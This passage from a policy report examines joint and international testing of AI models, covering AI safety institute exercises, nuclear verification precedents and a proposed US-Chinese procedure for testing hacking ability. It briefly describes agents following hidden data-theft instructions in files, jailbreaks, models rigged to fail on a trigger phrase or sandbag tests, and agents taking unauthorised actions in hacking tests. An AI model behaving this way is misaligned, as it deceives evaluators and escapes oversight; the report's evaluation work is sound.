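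Separate task sets would need to be large, but realistic hacking tasks are scarce. Cybench, a public set of professional-level hacking puzzles that several institutes use, has 40 tasks. If two teams each used a separate set of 40 and measured scores around 50%, their results would have to differ by about 22 points for the difference to reach two standard errors. A government that suspected its rival of lowering a score by ten points could not show it with so few tasks.

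### Safety across languages

In the American run of MMMLU, Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The Network's next exercise, in February 2025, tested whether safeguards also weaken outside English. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

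The institutes took 699 English prompts from three existing collections, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). They translated most of them into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, which made over 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin runs on their own systems. Another AI model graded the answers, and people at the institutes checked the grades in their own languages.

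*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reported that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Most other languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15 points of it. Results were weakest on jailbreaks, where at least one of the models responded acceptably only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

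The figures on disagreement between graders are more useful for joint testing. The AI judge disagreed with the human grader on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. When they disagreed, the tested model had usually opened with a warning and then helped anyway. For example, when asked whether a lock of a named man's hair would work for a DNA test, a model listed some legal cautions along with the practical requirements. The AI judge accepted the answer because of the cautions, while the human grader rejected it for enabling the test.

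Graders also sometimes changed their own verdict when they saw the same prompt again. Canada's team, which graded the Cantonese answers, found that national law had made a prompt about *The Waste Land* useless as a test, because T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

These problems would matter less for a declaration about hacking, where the model either breaks into the machine or doesn't, but they would matter a great deal if states wanted to declare that their models' safeguards work. Even friendly institutes struggle over a lock of hair, and a joint American and Chinese panel would struggle over much more because Washington and Beijing have very different ideas of what a model should refuse.

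The published results are labelled "Model A" and "Model B" and do not identify which model is Mistral's and which is Google's. This probably made the exercise easier to run. France's institute, for example, took part in a test of a French company's model, but the score could not affect the company's reputation. A declaration would have to name the model, so testers would face pressures that were absent here.

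### Agents and hacking

The July 2025 exercise, the Network's largest, dealt with agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on hacking. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) gives the full account.

For the strand on fraud and leaks, Singapore ran two models, one closed and one open-weight, on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The languages were the same as in the previous exercise, except that Hindi replaced Cantonese and Malay. Some tasks asked the agent to do something plainly criminal. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data. In a further group, the agent could cause harm through carelessness, such as by posting a batch of messages when one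 contained a password. France and Kenya supplied some of the tasks. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's grading in English.

The closed model behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, with a mean of 46%. The open-weight model did so in 14% to 35%, with a mean of 23%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two AI judges disagreed with the human graders on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average, and were usually more lenient.

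France's team considered the overall pass rate extremely difficult to interpret, because an agent passed a criminal task by refusing it but failed an innocent one if it refused. Canada's team noticed a more worrying problem in Farsi, where the agents often left harmful tasks half finished because they were bad at using the translated tools, not because they had become more cautious. The team expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. A declaration based on such scores could report incompetence as safety, and would go out of date with the next model.

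The hacking strand came closest to what a capability declaration would need. UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models, "Model E" and "Model F", on Cybench and on the 79 easier puzzles of another public benchmark, InterCode. They agreed to start with ten attempts per task, a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and a fixed temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. They then divided the settings among themselves and varied them one at a time. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results.

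The choice of benchmark affected success rates far more than any setting did. In one set of runs, Model E solved 67.5% of attempts on InterCode and 10.5% on Cybench, while Model F solved 56.5% on InterCode and 8.2% on Cybench. Rewording the instructions had no significant effect. Neither did removing one of the agent's tools, because the models mostly used another method. For example, they ran Python from the command line when the tool for running it was removed. Doubling the token budget added almost no successes.

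This is fairly good news for joint testing, since it means two teams can differ in small ways and still get similar scores. But the models tested were weak, and they stopped making progress long before they used up their tokens. States would declare only more capable models, and Seah and colleagues warned that a tight token budget could understate what such models can do.

The transcripts also revealed faults in the tests that someone who saw only the final scores would have blamed on the models. A keyword search found signs of trouble with the test machines in 13% of Model E's failed InterCode attempts and 40% of Model F's. On one task, both models failed all ten times, and the testers found that the machine could not reach an online file that an ordinary browser could open. The instructions for another task were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and this error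 caused four failures in ten attempts.

Scoring rules also made a large difference, because the result on about half of the InterCode tasks depended on how many attempts counted. Model E solved 39 of the 79 tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, and Model F did so on 45.

Even the finished report contradicts itself. In the statistical analysis, a higher temperature hurt Model E's performance and did not affect Model F's. The closing list of findings swaps the two models, and UK AISI's summary repeats the swapped version. The report doesn't name the models, so outside readers can't rerun them to find out which version is right. This is a small embarrassment between allies, but if it happened in a declaration, a rival could reasonably ask what else had gone wrong.

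The United States, which has the strongest closed models, is not listed as a participant in either 2025 exercise, although the hacking strand used an American adaptation of Cybench. It therefore had no team in the Network's most relevant work on hacking.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In autumn 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025, and UK AISI tested two closed models before release: an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, a few weeks later, OpenAI's o1. Both models are long obsolete, but the tests are still the nearest thing to a joint team examining an unreleased closed model.

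The testing was only partly joint. The institutes discussed methods and helped each other interpret the findings, but they ran "separate but complementary tests", according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. To test hacking, the American institute used Cybench, while the British institute used 47 tasks sorted by difficulty, 32 of which it had developed privately. Each published hacking score therefore comes from one government's testers.

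| Model | Tester | Hacking tasks | Score | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | United States | Cybench, 40 tasks | 32.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Britain | "Apprentice" level, 14 tasks | 36% | 29% |
| o1 | United States | Cybench, 40 tasks | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | Britain | "Apprentice" level | 36% or 46% | 46% |

A task counted as solved if the model completed it at least once in ten attempts. Claude scored 2.5 percentage points below the best comparison model on the 40 American tasks and seven points above it on the 14 British tasks. Each gap amounts to one task, which is too small a difference to show that the two results disagree.

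The o1 results differ more. In the American test, o1 beat the best comparison model by ten points and solved three cryptography puzzles that no other model had solved. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that it scored ten points below the best comparison model in the British test, but the technical report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) gives a British score of 46%, level with that model. One of the two published figures must be wrong. Under a threshold agreement, ten points could decide whether a company had to restrict access to its model.

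Where the US and British institutes tested the same thing, their results agreed. Both attacked Claude's safeguards, the US institute with public jailbreaks and the British institute with some private ones as well, and both routinely succeeded. A conclusion is more convincing when two teams reach it by different methods than when one team reaches it twice, so separate tests can be valuable if they address the same question.

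Britain published no biology results for either model. The Americans did, using public multiple-choice questions. In their tests, access to DNA-analysis software raised Claude's score on questions about DNA and protein sequences above that of human experts. Britain's partners presumably learned more in private, but other governments could read nothing about what the British had found in biology, one of the two fields that worry them most.

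The institutes ran both tests during a limited period of access before release. In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote that more time and resources would have allowed firmer conclusions. The o1 they received was an early version that had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so both teams adapted their software to help it recover from errors. They made no claims about other versions. So even two friendly governments, with the developer's cooperation, were describing a model slightly different from the one the public got.

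Outside experts from the NSA and CISA helped the American team with o1 by reading the hacking transcripts and commenting on how realistic the tasks were. An ally may find that reassuring, but a rival would see that an intelligence agency was involved.

### The Network since December 2025

The Network met in San Diego in December 2025 and dropped "safety" from its name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name fits the members' work up to then, which was mostly working out how to measure things. It also suits governments that want to talk about adoption and trust more than danger.

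In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Testers should:

- state what an evaluation is for before running it
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- match the elicitation to the purpose, whether that is best-case or everyday performance
- check quality, for example by reading transcripts
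- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- give the uncertainty and test under realistic conditions
- take account of different languages and cultures

Few testers would object to this list, which makes it a useful common starting point for people from different governments. The five open questions are harder. Members had not settled whether an evaluation needs a theory of how an ability would lead to harm, what to put first when money is short, how fixed a report template should be, how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it, or what testers should share and what they should keep back. A declaration could fail outright over the last question.

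UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that in July Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible about aims and methods, but for withholding details of jailbreaks and datasets on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. This is sensible advice for publishing on the internet, but applied to a declaration, it would leave a foreign government with the least evidence on the abilities it most wanted to check.

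The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, at a meeting in Seoul in the same month. The document is for outside testers who run existing tests that a computer can grade, but much of it would also help two governments compare scores. It recommends that testers record the exact model version, the company serving it, the code, the settings and whether the safeguards were on. It also recommends that they keep full logs, check a sample of the AI judges' grades against human grades, and compare early results with the developer's own figures in case they have been given a badly configured copy.

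It also deals with a common way of inflating a score. Testers who keep adjusting their prompts on the tasks they later report will end up with prompts that suit those tasks. The document therefore recommends using a handful of tasks for exploring, 70% to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30%, left untouched until the end, for the final score. It offers these shares as a rule of thumb, and they should be no more than that, because a small test set would leave too few tasks for a precise final score. With 100 tasks, the final score would rest on 20 to 30, and its standard error near 50% would be nine to eleven percentage points.

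The document does not cover agents, attacks on safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise couldn't, how to build new tests, or how to interpret results. A declaration about hacking would need at least three of these: agents to do the hacking, new tasks that the model had not seen in training, and agreement on what the score means. Many of the document's practices carry over to agents, which the members plan to work on next, but for now the shared guidance is most complete for the tests that matter least to a rival state.

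### From exercises to declarations

The Network has mainly practised three of the six steps behind a declaration: choosing tests, running them and scoring them. Most of the models it tested were open-weight, so it rarely had to negotiate access. The US-British tests depended on Anthropic and OpenAI for access, and both companies were willing to cooperate.

The most transferable result is still the one from the 2024 exercise with maths problems. Singapore and its partners needed each other's code and logs to explain a gap of six points, but they did not need to trust each other. Two rival governments could use the same procedure if each could be sure that the other's logs were genuine and complete. Allied institutes have never had to prove this to one another, and proving it would be among the main problems for joint teams between adversaries.

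Speed is another concern. The full report on the agents exercise appeared about six months after the exercise, which is respectable for research but slower than the pace at which leading AI companies release new models. A declaration on the same schedule would describe a model that its developer had already replaced.

China is unlikely to join the Network soon. In February 2026 NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) described the American aims in it as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and working to "counter authoritarian influence", which Beijing would take to mean China. But the guidance is public, and so are most of the benchmarks and both of the main software packages, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. A laboratory in Shanghai could keep the same logs, use the same settings and report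 the same error bars without permission, and a foreign government could then check its results much more easily.

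## Joint teams between rival states

Rival states have measured or inspected each other's sensitive nuclear technology before. In 1988 American and Soviet teams each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Since the early 1990s inspectors from Argentina and Brazil have checked nuclear plants in each other's countries. Both arrangements worked, but for reasons that only partly apply to AI.

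### The Joint Verification Experiment

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons of more than 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified it until 1990, mainly because they disagreed over how to measure explosions on each other's territory.

Seismometers abroad could pick up the shock, but the same bomb shakes the ground differently in different rock. Seismologists estimate the magnitude *m* of a blast of *Y* kilotons with formulas such as these:

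- Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*
- Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

A legal 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk would therefore register a magnitude of about 6.08. Anyone who put that reading into the Nevada formula would get more than 450 kilotons and accuse Moscow of exceeding the limit threefold. The US government corrected for the difference in rock, but experts argued for years about how large the correction should be.

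In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union sent senior weapons scientists to Geneva to help the diplomats, and they decided to settle the matter by experiment, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. One bomb would be exploded in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk, and both sides would measure each blast on site. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets to Hold Joint Nuclear Tests* (1987) reported the plan that November. Teams visited each other's sites in January 1988, ministers signed the agreement in Moscow in May, and the explosions followed on 17 August and 14 September.

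Each team brought its own instruments. The Americans wanted to prove a method called CORRTEX. It uses a cable in a hole drilled beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up while a recorder sends electrical pulses down it and times the echoes. The speed at which the cable shortens gives the size of the blast. American officials said the method was accurate to within about 30%, so a 150-kiloton blast might be measured at anything from 115 to 195 kilotons. Photographs in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* show that the US Air Force flew 130,000 pounds of this equipment to Semipalatinsk, where an American crew worked on the drilling. The Soviet team set up its own recording trailer in Nevada.

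The visitors could stand beside the sealed container before the hosts lowered it into the ground, but they could not look inside. Both delegations included intelligence agents, and the Soviet scientists' presence caused tension among the Nevada workers, according to the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004).

Both blasts fell within the planned range of 100 to 150 kilotons. In a statement on the day of the second test (Reagan Library, 1988), the White House called CORRTEX effective and nonintrusive and urged the Soviet Union to accept it for routine use. The United States was promoting its own instrument during a negotiation, and the Soviet side still preferred seismometers.

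Under the protocol of June 1990, the other side could both put cables in the ground and use seismic stations inside the host country for tests planned above 50 kilotons. For tests planned above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors to examine the hole and take rock samples. The host could fit devices that stopped the cables from picking up information about the bomb's design. The protocol counted all explosions within a tenth of a second and a circle two kilometres across as a single test, so that nobody could split a large test into several small ones.

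The treaty came into force in December 1990. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test that October, so the Americans never used their new rights at a Soviet site. The experiment had taken less than a year to plan and run, but the two states agreed on the rules too late for them to matter much.

Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result of the work there was the chance to talk to American physicists. Other participants remembered it the same way, and years of cooperation between the laboratories followed. But the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough* noted that neither government publicly marked the thirtieth anniversary in 2018. Personal trust helped the work, but a declaration regime couldn't depend on it.

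### Argentine inspectors in Brazil

Argentina and Brazil both built uranium enrichment plants outside international control, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. After both countries returned to civilian rule in the 1980s, their presidents visited each other's once-secret plants. In 1991 the two governments founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro.

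ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. Most inspectors work for their own country's nuclear authority or a similar institution, and ABACC borrows them for each mission. The top post alternates between the two nationalities, and each government appoints two of the four members of the governing commission.

The inspectors check each plant's account of its nuclear material. They start with the stock at the last count, add what has arrived, subtract what has left, and compare the result with what they measure. If a plant began with 500 kg, received 120 kg and shipped 90 kg, it should hold 530 kg. If the inspectors measure 522 kg, they have to judge whether measurement error could explain the 8 kg difference.

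Under a four-way agreement signed in December 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also inspects the plants that ABACC inspects. The two agencies share equipment and often inspect together, but each has to reach its own conclusion.

Critics doubt ABACC's independence because its inspectors usually return to jobs in their own country's nuclear industry or regulator. As friendly neighbours, Argentina and Brazil might also prefer to overlook each other's problems. They have had common interests against outsiders, and for decades both resisted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access. The IAEA also draws its own conclusions, which is a good answer to this criticism but makes it hard to tell how far other countries would trust ABACC alone.

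ABACC is also limited as a precedent because Argentina and Brazil had largely made peace before they founded it, and neither had nuclear weapons. It shows that cross-inspection can keep former rivals honest for decades, but it is much weaker evidence that the same staffing rule would work between the United States and China.

### From bombs to software

In both cases, it helped that the parties agreed on exactly what they were measuring, that both could check the instruments, and that each accepted the same requirements it placed on the other.

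An AI model can meet the first condition better than a bomb in one respect, because testers can run the same model again, whereas a nuclear explosion happens only once. They can confirm that the version is the same by checking the fingerprint of its weights. The test result still goes out of date when the company updates the model.

A worse problem is that models can be copied. Nuclear accounting works because uranium moved to a secret site is missing from the declared one. A company can copy a model to another data centre, train it further and leave the original where the inspectors found it. A joint team could therefore establish what the model it tested can do, but not whether the country has a better one.

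Checking the instrument is also harder. A cable and a recorder are physical objects that the host can inspect, and shock waves follow the same physics in both countries. An AI test needs computers that can run the model, and the host will insist on controlling them to protect the weights. The visitors then can't be sure that those machines aren't secretly running a weaker version of the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers the hardest case, in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users all collude to deceive the verifier. Most of the research challenges it lists were getting little or no attention in early 2025.

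Reciprocity is difficult because many of China's best models are open-weight. If a joint team tested one of these and one closed American model under equal rules, China would gain access to the closed model in exchange for one that Americans could already download. A fair exchange would need two closed models or two open ones.

Private ownership of AI systems complicates this further. The American and Soviet governments owned their bombs, but Anthropic owns Mythos and has refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to it. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, mention that refusal and want the official talks to leave out Chinese access to American models. They quote an analyst who calls the idea "politically radioactive".

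Brazil faced a milder version of the secrecy problem in 2004, when it put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant and told the IAEA that the centrifuge design was a trade secret. After months of argument, the inspectors agreed to view the surrounding pipes and valves instead, because they needed to know where the uranium went, not how the centrifuges worked. AI testers could similarly agree to see a model's answers but not its weights. This would be a weaker check than the one at Resende, though, because testers who can't retrain a model may miss some of what it can do.

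### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

Most recent proposals for US-Chinese work on testing are limited to discussing methods. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues for "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons while exchanging practices with the other. MacCarthy and Schonander also want the two sides to exchange testing protocols without negotiating commitments. The Center for American Progress has proposed a working group on how each side uses testing.

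Some proposals go further, but without a mixed team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which the United States and China would each run their own verification, and a shared technical body would pass everything it learned to both. Under a plan in Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, authorised auditors would test all models against common standards.

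On the Chinese side, Dong (2026) of Tsinghua University argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that trust doesn't have to come first. Dong wants scientists from both countries to help decide which abilities to test and what evidence to require, and calls for verification that is "continuous, independent and jointly designed". This proposal comes closest in spirit to the 1988 experiment, though it doesn't say who would run the tests.

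Unofficial meetings have moved in the same direction. At a dialogue in Venice in 2024, Western and Chinese scientists identified verification as a possible area for joint research, and participants at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 called for red lines that outsiders could verify. Such contacts can make later cooperation between governments easier. In 1986, two years before the official experiment, an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismometers near Semipalatinsk.

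James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked at a Brookings event in October whether arms control was the right model for AI at this stage. He answered, "The short answer is no," and cited different views of the risks and a lack of data, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). A joint test could supply some of the data, which is a reason to try one before negotiating any limits.

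### How a US-Chinese team might test two models

The procedure below is hypothetical and covers only hacking. It combines parts of the two nuclear cases with what allied institutes have learned from testing together.

1. **Choose the models.** Each government names one closed model, with its developer's consent. For a first attempt, both could be a year old, so that a leak would cost less. Both teams record the fingerprints.

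2. **Agree on the tasks.** Each side brings 40 hacking tasks in sealed files. The other side picks 20 of them at random, opens them and looks for tricks, such as a phrase that the home model has learned to treat as a signal to fail. The team discards those 20 and uses the rest.

3. **Mix the staff.** Following ABACC's rule, Chinese testers lead the work on the American model and Americans lead on the Chinese one. The home side may want a low score, so it should not decide how hard to try. Its engineers stay in the room to fix faults and watch for theft.

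4. **Prepare the computers.** The host provides them, in its own country and cut off from the internet. The visitors choose the machines at random from a larger batch. Sealed hardware could eventually add stronger guarantees.

5. **Calibrate.** Before the real test, the team runs an open-weight model that both sides have already tested at home. If it solves half the tasks at home but only a third on the host's machines, something is wrong with the set-up.

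6. **Run the test.** Each task gets the same number of attempts and the same computing budget. The visitors then get a fixed period to try for a higher score with any method they are willing to let the host see.

7. **Score it twice.** The two nationalities grade the logs in separate rooms and exchange sealed results at the same moment. They discuss only the tasks on which they differ.

8. **Write one record.** It gives the fingerprint, settings, both scores and any remaining disagreement. Both governments get the same copy, and the team repeats the whole procedure in the other country.

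The random check in the second step is quite powerful. Suppose one side has rigged 5 of its 40 tasks. The chance that all five escape when the other side opens 20 is

(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 0.024,

or about one in 42. Opening only 10 would raise it to about 22%. This assumes that the inspectors recognise a rigged task when they see one, which they may not. It also uses up half of a scarce supply of good tasks.

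If the American and Chinese graders scored the tasks separately, their results would show whether a grading dispute matters. Suppose the American graders count 24 successes in the 40 remaining tasks and the Chinese graders count 21. The recorded range would be 52.5% to 60%, so both scores would be above a 50% threshold. If the counts were 21 and 18, the graders would disagree about whether the model had crossed it. Statistical error would also add uncertainty, and it would be larger than the gap between the graders in either case, so a real declaration would need more tasks.

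Calibration would catch a host whose computers were badly configured or slow for every model, but it would miss software that recognised the reference model and interfered only with the model being tested. The isolation in the fourth step protects both countries from the models as well as from each other. Dong reports that Britain's institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during controlled hacking tests, and neither country would want another to happen on a Chinese network during an American visit.

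A joint team might be hard to staff. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that when the United States and China discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the talks drifted into trade. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds the same mismatch inside each country, where the people who know how to evaluate models are often not the people with authority. A joint team would need someone on each side who could settle technical disputes without referring each one to the capital.

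### The risk of teaching a rival

Many American officials would object that a joint team would help a rival build better AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could happen. Methods for drawing out a model's abilities in tests can also make the model more useful to its owner. Asking models to "think step by step" began as a prompt that raised test scores, and some developers later built it into their products. A developer can also use a good test of a dangerous ability to strengthen that ability, by adjusting a model until its score rises. Tests of hacking or weapons knowledge may reveal what a government knows about those subjects, and visitors with privileged access could tamper with the host's systems.

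For these reasons Bucknall and colleagues consider joint evaluation harder than joint work on verification methods or shared protocols, though they don't think rivals should avoid it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) favours sharing how to organise adversarial testing, but not the prompts that get models to disclose sensitive data or the specialist knowledge that testers feed into models in fields such as biology. That distinction would be awkward for a joint team.

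Sheehan replies that governments should compare the gain in safety with the gain in capability. If a technique makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, a country should want even its adversary to adopt it. This argument is persuasive for safeguards but works less well for a hacking test, which aims to get the most dangerous performance out of the model. There is also no reliable way to calculate the two percentages beforehand.

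A better reply is that earlier rivals limited what they shared. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing the weapon's design. The Open Skies Treaty let countries photograph each other from the air, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Bucknall and colleagues cite both cases.

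An AI team could also limit what each side learns by using published hacking tasks and methods and letting only scores leave the building. A rival would learn little from this that it couldn't read online. But testers in the allied exercises found broken tasks and grading errors by reading full transcripts, so graders would still need to see the transcripts on site, and they would remember some of what they read. The scores would also show only what the model could do with well-known methods. If American testers withheld their best techniques, Beijing would learn less, but Washington would have a weaker check on the Chinese model.

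This compromise is most reasonable for hacking, because so many tasks and tools are already public. The objection is much stronger for biology, where a convincing test might require experts to explain which steps in making a pathogen are hard. A government that already knew this would have good reason not to tell anyone.

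## A neutral international testing body

A joint team requires two rival states to share a room, a set of tasks and a computer. An international body could do the testing instead, or pass it to laboratories in other countries. Two organisations already work this way in other fields. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the ban on chemical weapons, and the IAEA checks that states use nuclear material as declared. Both send much of their laboratory work to institutes that belong to national governments, including some governments that are hostile to each other.

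### The OPCW's laboratories

On 28 February 2025, Ukrainian border guards near the village of Mariivka shot at an approaching drone and found two gas grenades in the wreckage. Investigators collected the grenades, soil and plants the next day, and Ukraine asked the OPCW to analyse them. The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025) describes how a team took over seven sealed samples, checked them against video of the collection and interviewed six people. The OPCW's laboratory then prepared two sets of portions while Ukrainian observers watched, and sent them to two outside laboratories, which worked separately. The grenades had contained CS, a tear gas that the Chemical Weapons Convention bans as a method of warfare. Ukraine received the report on 20 June and asked the OPCW that day to publish it.

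The OPCW could check seals, dates and witnesses, but Ukraine had chosen what to hand over. A neutral body would have the same problem if Country A gave it a version of Heron and said it was the best one.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two laboratories to test any sample that leaves an inspected site, and the OPCW's director-general picks them. In an ordinary inspection, the host's staff take the sample while the inspectors watch. According to the OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB*, the inspection team then divides it into eight portions: one for the host, two for testing on the spot and five in reserve for outside laboratories. A host that disputes the result therefore has some of the same material to test. The inspectors' report is confidential and goes first to the host, which can attach comments, and then to the director-general. If serious doubts remain, the director-general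 must tell the Executive Council, a committee of member states.

Any laboratory in a member state can apply to join the network, according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. The OPCW doesn't reveal which laboratories worked on each case, making it harder for a government to pressure them. To qualify, a laboratory needs outside accreditation of its quality system and either three As or two As and a B in three consecutive proficiency tests. To stay in the network, it normally has to take a test every calendar year.

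In the latest test, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, 25 laboratories looked for seven chemicals that the organisers had added to the samples. A South Korean laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one assessed the reports. The OPCW (2026) reported that twelve laboratories got an A, eight a B, three a C and two a D. Hungary's army laboratory named all seven chemicals and still got a D, because its data did not properly support any of them. An AI institute that reported the right score without usable logs would deserve the same mark.

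The pass rule is strict. If a laboratory gets an A with probability *a* and a B with probability *b*, and its results are independent from one test to the next, its chance of qualifying over three tests is

*a*³ + 3*a*²*b*.

That comes to 0.33 with the shares from the latest test (*a* = 0.48, *b* = 0.32), so a laboratory with average results would qualify about one time in three. Any laboratory that makes a mistake must explain the cause in writing before it can enter the next test. A laboratory that does badly enough is suspended or loses its status, and either way it gets no more real samples.

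The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) listed 29 laboratories in 24 states in March. Going by the published grades, the four suspended laboratories are in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. The United States, China and Russia have two laboratories each on the list and Iran has one, and none of these seven had scored below a B since 2023. Most laboratories on the list belong to armed forces or defence ministries, but the OPCW never relies on one laboratory alone, so nobody has to believe that a Russian army laboratory is impartial. This is encouraging for AI testing, where many of the competent testers are also close to the security services.

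A good grade shows that a laboratory can do the work, but not that it will report honestly in a case its government cares about. The OPCW has a partial remedy, which it practised in 2003. A laboratory in Singapore made a sample, and the OPCW sent portions to laboratories in Britain, South Africa and the United States. With each portion it packed two vials that looked the same, a control to which it had added a known chemical and a blank with nothing to find. All three laboratories identified the chemical in the control, reported nothing in the blank, and found the same banned substance in the real sample. According to the OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003), one found a second substance after heavily concentrating its portion, so results in chemical testing, too, can depend on the tester's effort.

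### Seibersdorf and its network

The IAEA does more of the testing itself. Its inspectors wipe surfaces in nuclear plants with cotton cloths, and its laboratory at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, can detect uranium or plutonium on them in amounts below a trillionth of a gram. In 2017 it was analysing about 400 samples a year and sharing the work with 18 national laboratories, including Russian and American ones, according to the IAEA's *Swipe Check*. Before sending samples out, staff remove the names of the country and the site and mix in control samples that the outside laboratories can't tell from real ones. A laboratory that wanted to protect its own country would therefore have trouble knowing which results to falsify.

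This division of labour came partly from a lack of capacity. *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* describes a period when Seibersdorf analysed nearly all nuclear material samples but could handle at most a fifth of the environmental ones. Member states run and pay for the outside laboratories, which cost the agency very little, according to *Accomplishing the Mission*.

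Cloth samples also help the IAEA to find activities that a state has not declared, because nobody can remove every trace of nuclear material from a plant. The method began in Iraq in the 1990s, when inspectors wiped objects from a bombed site with cotton towels and found uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched. A secret AI model leaves no such traces on the computer that runs the declared one, so a neutral body for AI could copy the IAEA's laboratories and still lack its best tool against hidden programmes.

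The IAEA also depends on states to admit its inspectors. In March 2026 its director general told the board that Iran was still giving inspectors access to facilities that the attacks of June 2025 had not damaged, but had otherwise failed to provide the reports and access that its agreement required (IAEA, 2026). In a later board document, the agency reported that it had been unable to draw a conclusion about Iran for 2025 (IAEA, 2026). The agency couldn't force Iran to grant access, but it could tell every member that it had been unable to reach a conclusion, and other governments could decide how to interpret that.

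### From vials to models

Splitting a sample between two institutes is easier with AI than with soil. Every copy of a model's weights is identical, and a digital fingerprint proves it, so both institutes can be certain that they tested the same model. The drawback is that giving an institute Heron's weights gives it the whole model, whereas it would learn little beyond the test result from a few grams of Country A's soil.

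Controls would also work, with some ingenuity. The body could train an open-weight model to fail at hacking tasks until a tester restores the ability with a little extra training. An institute that reported this model as harmless would have shown that it doesn't try hard enough. The blank would be a model that really can't do the tasks, to catch testers who exaggerate. But models are harder to disguise than vials, because they have recognisable habits of style and a tester can ask a model who made it. An institute could then test the models that looked like controls thoroughly and its own country's models less thoroughly.

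How many institutes should test each model? Suppose an institute has a 5% chance of missing a dangerous ability through its own mistakes. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the methods all institutes share can't find it. The chance that *n* institutes all miss it is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05^*n*,

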